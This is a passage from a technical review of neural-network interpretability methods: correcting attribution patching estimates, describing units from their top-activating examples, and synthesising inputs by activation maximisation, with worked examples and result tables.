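| 0 to 6 | 0.498 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.508 | 0.498 |
| 2 to −4 | −0.863 | −0.630 | 2.3 | −2.069 | −0.884 | −0.869 |

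In the second row, the reliability score is 0 although the estimate is three times too large, because the sigmoid has no curvature at z = 0. In the third row, the correction overshoots because the formula assumes that the curve keeps bending downwards as it does at z = 2, but the curve flattens out long before z = −4.

Five corrected steps avoid the worst errors, but five midpoint gradients are more accurate in every row and need half as many backward passes. Their advantage extends beyond the sigmoid. Under the assumption behind the 1/K² bound, their error bound is a quarter as large for the same number of steps.

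On real networks, the reliability score is a useful but rough warning. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 components of Pythia-410M, looking for estimates that were off by more than 50%. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of them, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

### Gains, and an overshoot

One correction reduced the median error over all attention heads by 72% to 90%, depending on the model. Zhang and Wang describe these figures as reductions in the error for the five most important heads, but their tables show much smaller reductions for those heads in most cases. The next table gives the average error for those five heads as a percentage of the range of measured effects. In the names task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the facts task, it completes a factual statement in which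 a random word has replaced one of the original words. The last column gives the error when the gradient is integrated along the patch of one head at a time.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps | Ten gradients per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
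| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 32.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

The corrections work well on the names task in most models. One attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest measured effect, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th, while one correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Attribution patching identified 19 of the 20 most important heads, and the corrected estimates identified all 20. The overall ranking of heads hardly changed.

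Pythia-410M is the exception. On the names task, a single correction raises the error from 22.3% to 47.5% because the patches are too long, much as in the third row of the sigmoid table. Five steps reduce the error to 18.0%.

Zhang and Wang also tested sparse autoencoder features in two layers of GPT-2. The correction reduced the average error by 81% to 86%, but little correction was needed because the original estimates already had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the measured effects.

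### Why integration should have been exact

On the facts task, integrating the gradient along each head's patch left errors of 32% to 64% with ten gradients per head. These errors are hard to explain, because by completeness the integral should equal the head's exact patching effect. Zhang and Wang make this argument and treat the method as the upper limit on accuracy, but they give no reason for the errors.

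The evidence suggests that the error doesn't come from using too few steps. Five corrected steps and ten gradients have different numerical errors, yet their results were within half a percentage point of each other on all three facts tasks where both were run. On the names task with Pythia-410M, the error rose from 17.3% to 18.5% when the number of gradients per head increased from 10 to 35. If both methods are close to the true integral, they must be estimating something different from what the activation patching runs measured. For example, the code may have patched different token positions in the two calculations, but this is only a guess.

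The later paper by Zhang, Zheng and Wang suggests that integration is not the cause. When they integrated the gradient for 256 neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the total error was, as the theory predicts, nearly the same as when they measured a similar number of neurons exactly. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the results on facts are weak evidence about how well any of the corrections work.

Integration with ten gradients had a lower error than both integration with 35 gradients and five corrected steps, and it takes the same compute as the five corrected steps. This also undermines a claim about speed by Zhang and Wang, who report that five corrected steps beat integration with 35 gradients while using 3.5 times less compute.

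### The cost of correcting a unit

Activation patching measures the effect of a single head exactly in one forward pass. Correcting the attribution patching estimate for that head takes one forward pass and two backward passes, and the result is still approximate. Integration with ten gradients takes ten forward and ten backward passes.

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so integration needs 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days per task and call it infeasible. Exact patching of every head needs only 1,024 forward passes, less than a tenth of the computation. They must have run exact patching, because their error figures compare each method with the measured effects.

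Zhang and Wang describe a version of the correction that could save time by computing a single Hessian-vector product for all the heads and reading off each head's share. But that share includes interactions with all the other heads, which don't change when only one head is patched.

Suppose F = a₁·a₂, both activations are 1, and patching sets them to 0. Patching a₁ alone changes F by −1, which the first-order estimate matches, so no correction is needed. But the joint calculation adds ½ to the estimate for a₁ because of its interaction with a₂, giving −0.5. Such interactions are large in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that for the median head in Qwen3-8B on the names task, the interaction terms with all other heads had a combined size 77 times that of the head's own curvature.

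Zhang and Wang suggest saving time by correcting only the heads with a high reliability score. They report 97% of the benefit in 28% of the time on GPT-2. But the score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the estimate, so computing it already requires the slow part of the correction. It would make more sense to measure the high-scoring heads exactly.

### Learning from a few exact measurements

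Guided-AP, the method in the paper by Zhang, Zheng and Wang, spends the computation on exact measurements and uses them to correct the remaining estimates. It relies on the fact that the errors of many neurons in a layer often have the same sign. For a single prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Run attribution patching on all neurons in the layer.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups and pick eight at random from each.
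3. Measure these 64 neurons exactly, and find the median difference between the measured effect and the estimate.
4. Measure another 192 neurons exactly, starting with the largest estimates.
5. Add the median difference to the estimates of all the neurons that were not measured.

Suppose five unmeasured neurons have errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and −0.01. Adding 0.03 to each estimate reduces the total absolute error from 0.13 to 0.06, even though the last neuron's estimate gets worse. Using the median also keeps a few extreme errors from distorting the shift.

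The sample in step 2 has to represent the whole layer. Calculating the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates instead increased the error in eight of nine settings.

The next table compares several methods on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. The error is the sum of all the neurons' errors divided by the sum of their measured effects, and the times are for one layer. The facts task here uses held-out factual prompts, scored by the difference between two logits, instead of the random-word version.

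| Method | Names: error | Names: seconds | Facts: error | Facts: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| One curvature correction for each of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Five corrected steps for each of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 | 1.76% | 169 |
| Exact measurement of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
| AtP* with exact measurement | 1.29% | 3.5 | 1.72% | 2.7 |
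| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| Exact measurement of all neurons | 0% | 125 | 0% | 53 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly. This is strong evidence against correcting neurons one by one, particularly since two of the three researchers had proposed the correction.

Plain attribution patching was already within 2% on this measure. The 20% to 70% errors in the earlier comparison are for the five most important attention heads and are on a different scale, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

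On the full set of 100 prompts per task, Guided-AP's average error was lower than that from spending the same time on exact measurements of the effects with the largest estimates. The reduction was 17% to 26% on Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B. Errors this small are sensitive to rounding. Recomputing the reference effects with more precise arithmetic in the network's final step gave a reduction of 10% to 23% on Gemma.

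The time saved depends on the accuracy required. On the names task, measuring the largest estimates took 16.4 seconds per layer to bring the error below 1%, while Guided-AP took 2.1. On a subject-verb agreement task, 32 exact measurements reached the same target in 0.4 seconds, while Guided-AP took 1.3. Guided-AP missed the target on the facts task.

Guided-AP does little to help find the most important neurons. It adds the same number to all the unmeasured estimates, which leaves their order unchanged, and both approaches already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Guided-AP is more useful when the sizes of the effects matter.

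### Reusing errors across prompts

Attribution patching makes similar errors for some heads on every prompt of a task. Guided-AP can therefore learn each head's average error from earlier prompts and add it to the head's average estimate on new ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,600 exact measurements from 50 prompts for each model and task. On the facts task, the learned corrections reduced the error in the average effects over 100 new prompts by 75% to 79%, without any exact measurements on those prompts.

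On the names task with Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure raised the error by 52%, probably because the procedure measured heads on the prompts where their estimates were largest, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical. Choosing the prompts at random would avoid this bias but use more measurements on heads with little effect.

The method can also use past errors to choose which heads to measure on a new prompt. With 16 measurements per prompt, including those used for learning, this lowered the error on the names task by 12% for Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with measuring the heads with the largest estimates.

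A variant learns from Hessian-vector products instead of exact measurements. Each head's change is given a random sign, so the interaction terms average out over repeated draws, leaving an estimate of each head's own curvature. With 128 measurements per new prompt, this variant lowered the error on the facts task by 31% to 35%, while learning from exact measurements made almost no difference.

These comparisons assume an analysis of 10,000 prompts. Where the corrections to average effects helped, it took roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the initial computation they required. For a study of 100 prompts, directly measuring the effects with the largest estimates was a better use of the same computation in every setting tested.

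## Describing a unit by the dataset inputs that activate it most

Attribution patching can show that a unit affects an output, but not what kind of input the unit responds to. Researchers usually find this out by looking at the unit's top-activating examples, the dataset inputs on which its activation is highest. They make errors when they treat a few of these extreme examples as typical of everything that activates the unit.

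### From a corpus to a description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, automated the whole process for sparse autoencoder features:

1. Run a corpus through the model and record the unit's activation on every token. They used 10 million tokens.
2. Select examples, with some of the surrounding text. In the simplest version, these are the k examples with the highest activation. They used 40 examples of 32 tokens each.
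3. Mark the tokens that activated the unit and describe what they have in common. A person can do this by eye, but Paulo and colleagues used the language model Llama 3.1 70B.
4. Score the description by how well it predicts the unit's activation on other examples. They used 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that didn't.

Writing the descriptions costs an estimated $200 per million features. For image models, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that units are much easier to interpret if the display also marks the most strongly activated patch of each image.

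Free-form descriptions can be vague, and two similar features may have quite different descriptions. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free-form descriptions with a structured language for describing text patterns. The structured descriptions were as accurate as ordinary sentences, but shorter and more consistent.

### Scoring a description

To score a description, researchers give it to a second language model and set that model one of three common tasks:

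- Simulation: predict the unit's activation on each token. The score is the correlation with the real activations.
- Detection: decide whether each passage as a whole activates the unit.
- Fuzzing: decide whether the tokens marked in each passage are ones that activate the unit.

Detection and fuzzing scores are accuracies, so guessing gives about 0.5. In one of Paulo and colleagues' tests, the median description scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while randomly assigned descriptions scored 0.51 on both. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with human ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

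A description can score well on one task and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues' pipeline described one feature as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scoring model could recognise a marked "is" as the right kind of word, but such verbs occur in most passages, so the description did little to help it pick out the passages that activate the feature.

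Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive passages also makes descriptions look more precise than they are. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, and its description correctly classifies 90% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones, for an accuracy of 90% on a balanced test. In 100,000 ordinary passages, the description would fit 90 of the 100 active passages and 9,990 inactive ones, so fewer than 1% of the passages it fits activate the feature. Random inactive passages are also easy to reject. If the description names a word, they seldom contain it, so they can't show whether the feature responds to that word everywhere or only in certain contexts.

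### Strong and weak activations

Suppose a unit fires strongly on 1,000 tokens of legal text and weakly on 9,000 tokens of recipes. Its top 20 examples are all from legal text, so the description will be "legal text", which covers a tenth of the tokens it fires on.

Whether the score reveals the error depends on how the active test passages are sampled. If all 100 also come from the top of the range, the description can score 100%. If they come in equal numbers from each tenth of the ranked activations, 10 are legal and 90 are recipes. The description then correctly classifies the 10 legal passages and, at best, all 100 inactive ones, so its accuracy is at most 110/200, or 55%.

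Sampling across activation levels applies the same remedy when writing the description. A random sample of 20 firings averages two legal tokens but has a 12% chance of containing none (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Taking two examples from each tenth guarantees two legal tokens and 18 from recipes. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) sorts activations into 20 bins and gives each example in a bin of size n a weight of 1/n^0.9, which favours rare activation levels. If the legal tokens filled one bin and the recipe tokens another, a sample of 100 would contain about 45 legal tokens and 55 from recipes.

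Across more than 500 features, Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on top examples were less accurate on average than those based on random samples or samples from each tenth. The top-example descriptions were better at rejecting inactive passages but missed more of the weak activations. For one feature, the description based on top examples was about buffers that separate or protect things, and it scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. A sample from the whole range also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the description based on it scored 0.95 and 0.93.

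For another feature, the top examples gave the better description. They were about food, often leftovers, and the description scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. The description from the wider sample was a vague statement about prepositions and articles, and it scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. Since scoring takes little compute, researchers can write one description from each kind of sample and keep the more accurate one.

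Coverage can also be measured by total activation instead of the number of firings. If a tenth of the firings are on legal tokens with an activation of 10, and the rest are on recipe tokens with an activation of 1, legal text accounts for 53% of the total activation. Which measure matters more depends on what later layers do with weak activations.

### Dependence on the corpus

The top examples can only come from the corpus being searched, which can make them misleading. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this with neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. In text from the website Quora, the sentences that activated the neuron most were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and were mostly about historical events. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of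 a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these corpora would have had a clear and confident description that missed the other two patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how they were chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of sets drawn at random. Across four corpora, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

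They also ranked sentences along random directions in the layer's activations, and both annotators found a pattern in 82% of those sets. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has a special role. Random directions probably show patterns because the layer places similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to be alike. Sentences from different corpora occupy different regions, so changing the corpus changes which group of similar sentences is at the extreme.

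The study found evidence that some of BERT's neurons are meaningful. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs tested, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four corpora, far more often than chance would produce. The annotated sample covered only 25 neurons, and each sentence was represented by a single vector. The advice to test descriptions on several corpora applies to newer models too.

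A dataset may contain no examples that activate a given sparse autoencoder feature. Paulo and colleagues studied an autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer, trained on the language model Gemma 2 9B. On their 10 million tokens, 15% of its features never fired, compared with only 1% on a corpus closer to the autoencoder's training data.

### Reading a description from the weights

Golimblevskaia and colleagues avoid the corpus altogether with a method called WeightLens. It works on transcoders, the networks that stand in for a model's MLP blocks in attribution graphs. Each transcoder feature has an input vector, and its product with a token's embedding measures how directly that token activates the feature. The method has three steps:

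1. Compute this product for every token in the vocabulary and keep the extreme values, more than about four standard deviations from the mean.
2. Find the features in earlier layers with unusually strong connections to this one, and add the tokens that describe them.
3. Run the candidate tokens through the model and keep only those that activate the feature.

The third step is necessary because many strong weights have no effect in practice. The method produced a description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the remaining features depend on context, which single tokens can't capture.

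Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared these weight-based descriptions with ones based on top-activating examples, using about 250 features per layer. They had a language model write new text from each description and measured how strongly the text activated the feature. Text from the weight-based descriptions generally activated it more strongly. The descriptions based on top examples better covered the inputs that activate a feature, probably because they can include context. Where WeightLens found no description, the descriptions from top examples were also poor, so the weights are a useful check on simple features but don't help with difficult ones.

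### Units with several meanings

Sampling inputs across activation levels reveals that a unit responds to different things, but doesn't separate them. A description that covers all of them can become too vague to use.

Sparse autoencoders reduce this problem. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compares sparse autoencoder features with ordinary neurons in a blind test, using 640 displays per layer. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret in every layer. But these ratings relied on the top examples, so they provide little evidence about weaker activations.

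Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, instead split the neuron itself, on the assumption that inputs with different meanings activate it through different units in the previous layer. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the k inputs that activate the neuron most.
2. For each one, multiply every activation in the previous layer by its weight to the neuron, which gives the exact contributions to the neuron's input.
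3. Cluster the inputs by their pattern of contributions, ignoring overall size.
4. Create one subunit per cluster. Each gets the weights that are important mainly for its own cluster, and the subunits share the remaining weights equally.

Suppose a neuron's input is 3d + 3v + s, where d responds to dogs, v to violins and s to both. The method splits it into 3d + ½s and 3v + ½s. The two parts always add up to the original input, so the rest of the network behaves exactly as before, which is not guaranteed with a sparse autoencoder.

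The results below are for the image model DINOv2. Coherence measures how similar a unit's top examples are to each other. The prediction score measures how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation across the whole test set, including weak activations.

| Units | Coherence | Prediction score | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |
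| Matching-pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE subunits | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

The subunits are much more coherent than the neurons, but their prediction score is only slightly higher than the best autoencoder's. The method also can only find meanings that appear among the top k inputs. In the example of legal text and recipes, it would create no subunit for recipes unless k exceeded 1,000.

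Sparse autoencoder and transcoder features can have several meanings too. Golimblevskaia and colleagues clustered each feature's examples by the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to the activation, and described each cluster separately. In Gemma-2-2B, they found an average of 1.05 clusters per feature in the first layer and 4.5 in layer 7. Some of these clusters may be variations on one meaning, since the number of clusters depends on the clustering settings.

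### Properties that occur together

Even if a unit has one meaning, its top examples usually have several properties in common. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature whose top images show birds with pale tail feathers. The feature could represent the colour, the position of the tail, or flight. More images of the same kind won't settle the question, because the properties keep appearing together.

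Gu and colleagues therefore change the feature's activation and look at how the image changes. If z is the feature's activation on an image patch and w is its direction, they add (γ − 1)·z·w to the patch's activation vector. A γ of 0 removes the feature and a γ of 2 doubles it. A separate network then turns the modified vectors back into an image. For the bird feature, raising the activation made the tail whiter, which suggests that the feature represents colour.

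They tested how useful these reconstructions were on 1,000 features, with five pairs of new images for each. The encoder represented the two images in each pair similarly, but they activated the feature very differently. The language model GPT-5.6 Terra had to pick the image with the higher activation, so guessing would be right half the time. The first three columns of results are for the image encoder DINOv3, and the last is the average over two encoders and four datasets.

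| Evidence given to the language model | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description from top examples | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% | 63.6% |
| Top examples | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% | 66.8% |
| Top examples and reconstructions | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% | 67.5% |
| Top examples and low-activation images | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% | 71.7% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% | 72.7% |

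Adding low-activation images improved accuracy by about five points, and adding reconstructions as well gained only one more. The low-activation images need no new network, so they are the obvious thing to add first to a set of top examples. The reconstructions improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of the eight settings and lowered it slightly in the eighth, ImageNet with DINOv3.

The gain may be modest partly because the intervention is unreliable. When Gu and colleagues raised or lowered a patch feature, its measured activation moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases, so a reconstructed image can suggest the wrong property.

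In text, a feature may fire on one word because of earlier words. Golimblevskaia and colleagues use attribution through the attention heads to find the earlier tokens that contributed, then hide the rest of the passage before asking a language model to describe the feature. One feature in Gemma-2-2B fired on words with no obvious connection. The contributing tokens showed that each word referred to something mentioned earlier or marked as definite by a word such as "the" or "this". Descriptions produced by this method from 24 million tokens were competitive with, and sometimes better than, descriptions based on top examples from 2.3 billion tokens.

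A researcher can also test competing explanations by writing new inputs for which they predict different results, such as a sentence that mentions a song but doesn't ask what it means. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) automated this process in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, using an agent that proposes several descriptions of a feature, tests them with targeted prompts and revises them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that the resulting descriptions are better than those a language model writes in one attempt.

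### Active units with little effect

Even a correct description of what activates a unit may not show how the unit affects the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off filters and found that strongly active units can have little effect. Patching a unit on its top examples is a simple way to check whether its activation affects the output on those examples.

Some units affect the output differently from what their top examples suggest. One feature in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "on" and certain verbs. Golimblevskaia and colleagues traced its effect on the next words and found that it mainly promotes phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". Paulo and colleagues found a feature that causes Gemma 2 9B to write words associated with reputation. Its input-based description scored only 0.6 on detection, because the contexts before such words have no simple pattern.

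Paulo and colleagues score descriptions of a feature's effect by changing the feature while the model writes. A second language model then estimates how probable the description is, given the resulting text:

S = average of [log p(description | text with the change) − log p(description | text without it)].

A positive score means that the changed text makes the description more likely. A very strong change can force the model to repeat one word, which is easy to describe. Features are therefore compared only at equal strength, measured by how far the change moves the model's next-word probabilities. On average, features with low fuzzing scores scored slightly higher on this test, so a poor description from top examples doesn't mean that the feature has no describable role.

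Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, combined descriptions drawn from the inputs that activate a feature most with two kinds of description based on the feature's effect on the output. The combination best predicted both which inputs activate a feature and how changing the feature affects the output.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that all the methods they tested, including those that used the weights or the attention heads, scored poorly at predicting how transcoder features affect the output. They suggest that changing one transcoder feature rarely has a large effect because other features have similar effects. If so, a correct description may score poorly because the feature's effect is too small to measure.

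## Synthesising an input that maximises a unit

Activation maximisation changes an input step by step until the chosen unit activates strongly, so it can produce inputs that aren't in the dataset. If the input is an image, the result is called a feature visualisation. An unrestricted search tends to find inputs unlike the training data, so much of the research on the method concerns which restrictions to add and what they hide.

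### Gradient ascent on the input

If a(x) is the unit's activation on input x, the problem is to find

x* = arg maxₓ a(x).

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method. It keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the input:

1. Start with an input x made of random noise.
2. Run a forward pass to get a(x).
3. Run a backward pass from the unit to get the gradient ∂a/∂x.
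4. Move the input a short way along the gradient: x ← x + η·∂a/∂x, where η is the step size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation stops rising or the steps run out.

A gradient map uses the same gradient once, at a real image. Synthesis uses each gradient only to predict the effect of a small step, so the first-order errors that affect attribution matter much less.

Without a limit on x, the activation can grow without bound. Simonyan and colleagues, who applied the method to ImageNet classifiers in 2013, therefore subtracted a penalty on the size of the image and maximised a(x) − λ‖x‖². For a linear unit a = w·x, the maximum is at x = w/(2λ), a scaled copy of the unit's weights. With w = (3, 1), λ = ½ and step size η = ½, the search moves from (0, 0) to (1.5, 0.5), then to (2.25, 0.75), and approaches (3, 1).

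Simonyan and colleagues produced recognisable pictures of several classes this way. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) combined stronger restrictions and made pictures for every channel of the image classifier GoogLeNet.

### Why the plain version produces noise

Olah and colleagues report that the plain version fills the image with noise and high-frequency patterns, where brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. They attribute part of the problem to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, because these layers leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They add that nobody fully understands the effect, but it seems closely related to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them).

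A toy unit shows how such a pattern can win. Take an image of four pixels arranged in a ring, and a unit that computes

a = 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − x₄ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + 2(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄).

The first bracket measures brightness and the second measures stripes. In natural images, neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the second bracket is near zero and the unit behaves as a brightness detector. But gradient ascent with a size penalty of λ = ½ ends at (3, −1, 3, −1), an image dominated by stripes. The unit's activation is 20 on this image, compared with 4 on the evenly bright image (1, 1, 1, 1). The synthesised image correctly shows what maximises the unit, but it is a misleading guide to how the unit behaves on natural images.

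### Penalties, random shifts and frequency space

The table shows how three remedies change the result for this unit. All except the last keep the size penalty.

| Restriction | Resulting image | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Size penalty only | (3, −1, 3, −1) | 20 |
| Roughness penalty | (1.4, 0.6, 1.4, 0.6) | 7.2 |
| Random shifts | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 |
| Fixed frequency magnitudes | (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9) | 4.8 |

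A roughness penalty subtracts the squared differences between neighbouring pixels from the objective, here with a weight of ½. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both also suppress genuine edges. If the toy unit measured only stripes, the penalty would still reduce their strength from 2 to 0.4.

Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image before each gradient step, so the search maximises the average activation over many slightly different copies. In the toy example, shifting by one pixel swaps the light and dark stripes. If half the steps include such a shift, the stripes cancel on average and only the brightness remains. For a unit that detected only stripes at a fixed position, the average gradient would be zero and the image would stay blank.

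A third remedy is to optimise in frequency space. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine. Olah and colleagues optimise these waves instead of the pixels, and scale them so that a step changes fine waves less than broad ones. Suppose the strength of the stripes in the toy image is a quarter of the number the search adjusts. The slope for that number is then a quarter as large, and changing the number has a quarter of the effect on the image, so each step from the starting point moves the stripes only a sixteenth as far. When the first step brings the brightness part to 1, the image is (1.125, 0.875, 1.125, 0.875) instead of (3, −1, 3, −1).

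This scaling only delays the stripes. With enough steps, the toy search still ends at (3, −1, 3, −1). In a real network, scaling can also change which local maximum the search reaches, and Olah and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from this and how much from faster progress. Their full method searched in frequency space for 2,560 steps. At each step, they randomly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

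*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) claims that optimising in frequency space inherently suppresses high-frequency artefacts. But the published update does not scale the frequencies, and without scaling, a gradient step on the frequency coefficients changes the image in the same direction as a step on the pixels. The random transformations in the procedure are a more likely reason for the cleaner images.

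### Fixing the magnitudes

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the frequency-space method fails on larger, newer networks. The images it produced for a vision transformer contained far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs, a problem they did not see in older networks such as VGG.

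Their method, MACO, uses the fact that each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. People recognise objects mainly from the phases. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over natural images and optimises only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}),

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, r holds the fixed magnitudes and φ holds the phases. The search takes 256 steps, with a random crop and added noise at each one. The last row of the toy table assumes that natural images have a brightness magnitude of 1 and a stripe magnitude of 0.1.

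Using the vision transformer FlexiViT, Fel and colleagues measured how removing the random transformations changes the distance between the picture's activations and those of real images of the class.

| Method | Class logit | Distance from real images |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with crops and noise | 5.05 | 618 |
| MACO with noise only | 8.18 | 680 |
| MACO with neither | 11.7 | 707 |
| Frequency space with transformations | 3.22 | 673 |
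| Frequency space without them | 12.4 | 736 |

Within each method, the pictures that activate the logit most are the least like real images. But MACO with crops and noise does better than the frequency-space method with transformations on both activation and realism, so a restriction can also help the search. Because the two methods used different transformations, the fixed magnitudes may not explain the whole difference.

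A drawback of fixing the magnitudes is that every frequency appears at its natural strength, even if it doesn't affect the unit. Fel and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the input gradients over the search and making the areas with small gradients transparent. They also concede that an image may need to depart from natural magnitudes to reveal a spurious feature, meaning one that the network uses although it is only incidentally related to the class.

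### Searching through a generator

A stronger restriction is to search only among the images that a generator can produce. The generator G is a network trained to turn a short list of numbers z into a realistic image, and the search adjusts z to maximise a(G(z)). If one eye is enough to activate a unit fully but the generator only produces complete faces, the picture will show a complete face. Olah and colleagues note that it may then be unclear which parts of the picture came from the network being studied and which came from the generator.

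Newer methods use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, optimise the text prompt given to Stable Diffusion:

1. A language model fills in the blanks in a sentence such as "a picture of a ___", guided by a set of adjustable numbers.
2. Stable Diffusion draws an image from the completed sentence.
3. The classifier processes the image, and a backward pass through the whole chain gives the gradient for the adjustable numbers.

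The result includes readable words as well as an image, but there may be no prompt that describes the particular curve or texture a unit responds to. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls this an information bottleneck, and guides the diffusion model with the activation of a sparse autoencoder feature instead of words.

Zhou and colleagues look for a distribution of images rather than a single maximum. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they take the one closest to natural images, as measured by the KL divergence. The answer is

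q(x) = p(x)·exp(β·a(x)) / Z,

where p is the distribution of natural images, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets the balance between activation and realism. Suppose natural images are of three kinds, with probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% and activations of 0, 2 and 6. At β = 1 the probabilities become 44%, 36% and 20%. At β = 2 the rarest kind makes up 96% of the samples.

In practice, a diffusion model stands in for p, and its biases affect the result. Images that the diffusion model gives zero probability can't appear, however strongly they activate the unit. With all these methods, a stronger prior gives a more natural picture, but more of the picture comes from the prior. Repeating the search with several priors helps to separate the prior's contribution from the unit's, because details that appear under all of them are more likely to come from the unit.

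### Choosing what to maximise

The picture also depends on the objective:

| Objective | What the search maximises |
|---|---|
| Neuron | Activation at one position in the image |
| Channel | Total activation of the same filter at all positions |
| Layer | Sum of the squared activations in a whole layer |
| Direction | A weighted sum of activations, such as a sparse autoencoder feature |
| Class logit | The score of a class before the softmax |
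| Class probability | The score after the softmax |

Each copy of the pattern increases a channel objective, so the image may show the pattern many times, whereas only the copy at one position increases a neuron objective.

An input can maximise a class's probability by lowering the logits of other classes, without showing much of the class itself. If there are two classes and both have a logit of 2, each has a probability of 50%. Raising the first logit to 6 lifts its probability to 98%, but so does lowering the second to −2. Simonyan and colleagues maximised logits for this reason, and got less clear pictures when they tried probabilities. Olah and colleagues also got better pictures from logits, but suggest the reason may be that the softmax is harder to optimise through.

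Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) report in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* that maximising logits gave the most recognisable pictures for a transformer that classifies tissue, although pathologists agreed on labels for these pictures much less often than for real tissue images. Probabilities may work better with a strong generator, because the generator keeps the picture realistic. DEXTER maximises the log probability when its target is a class.

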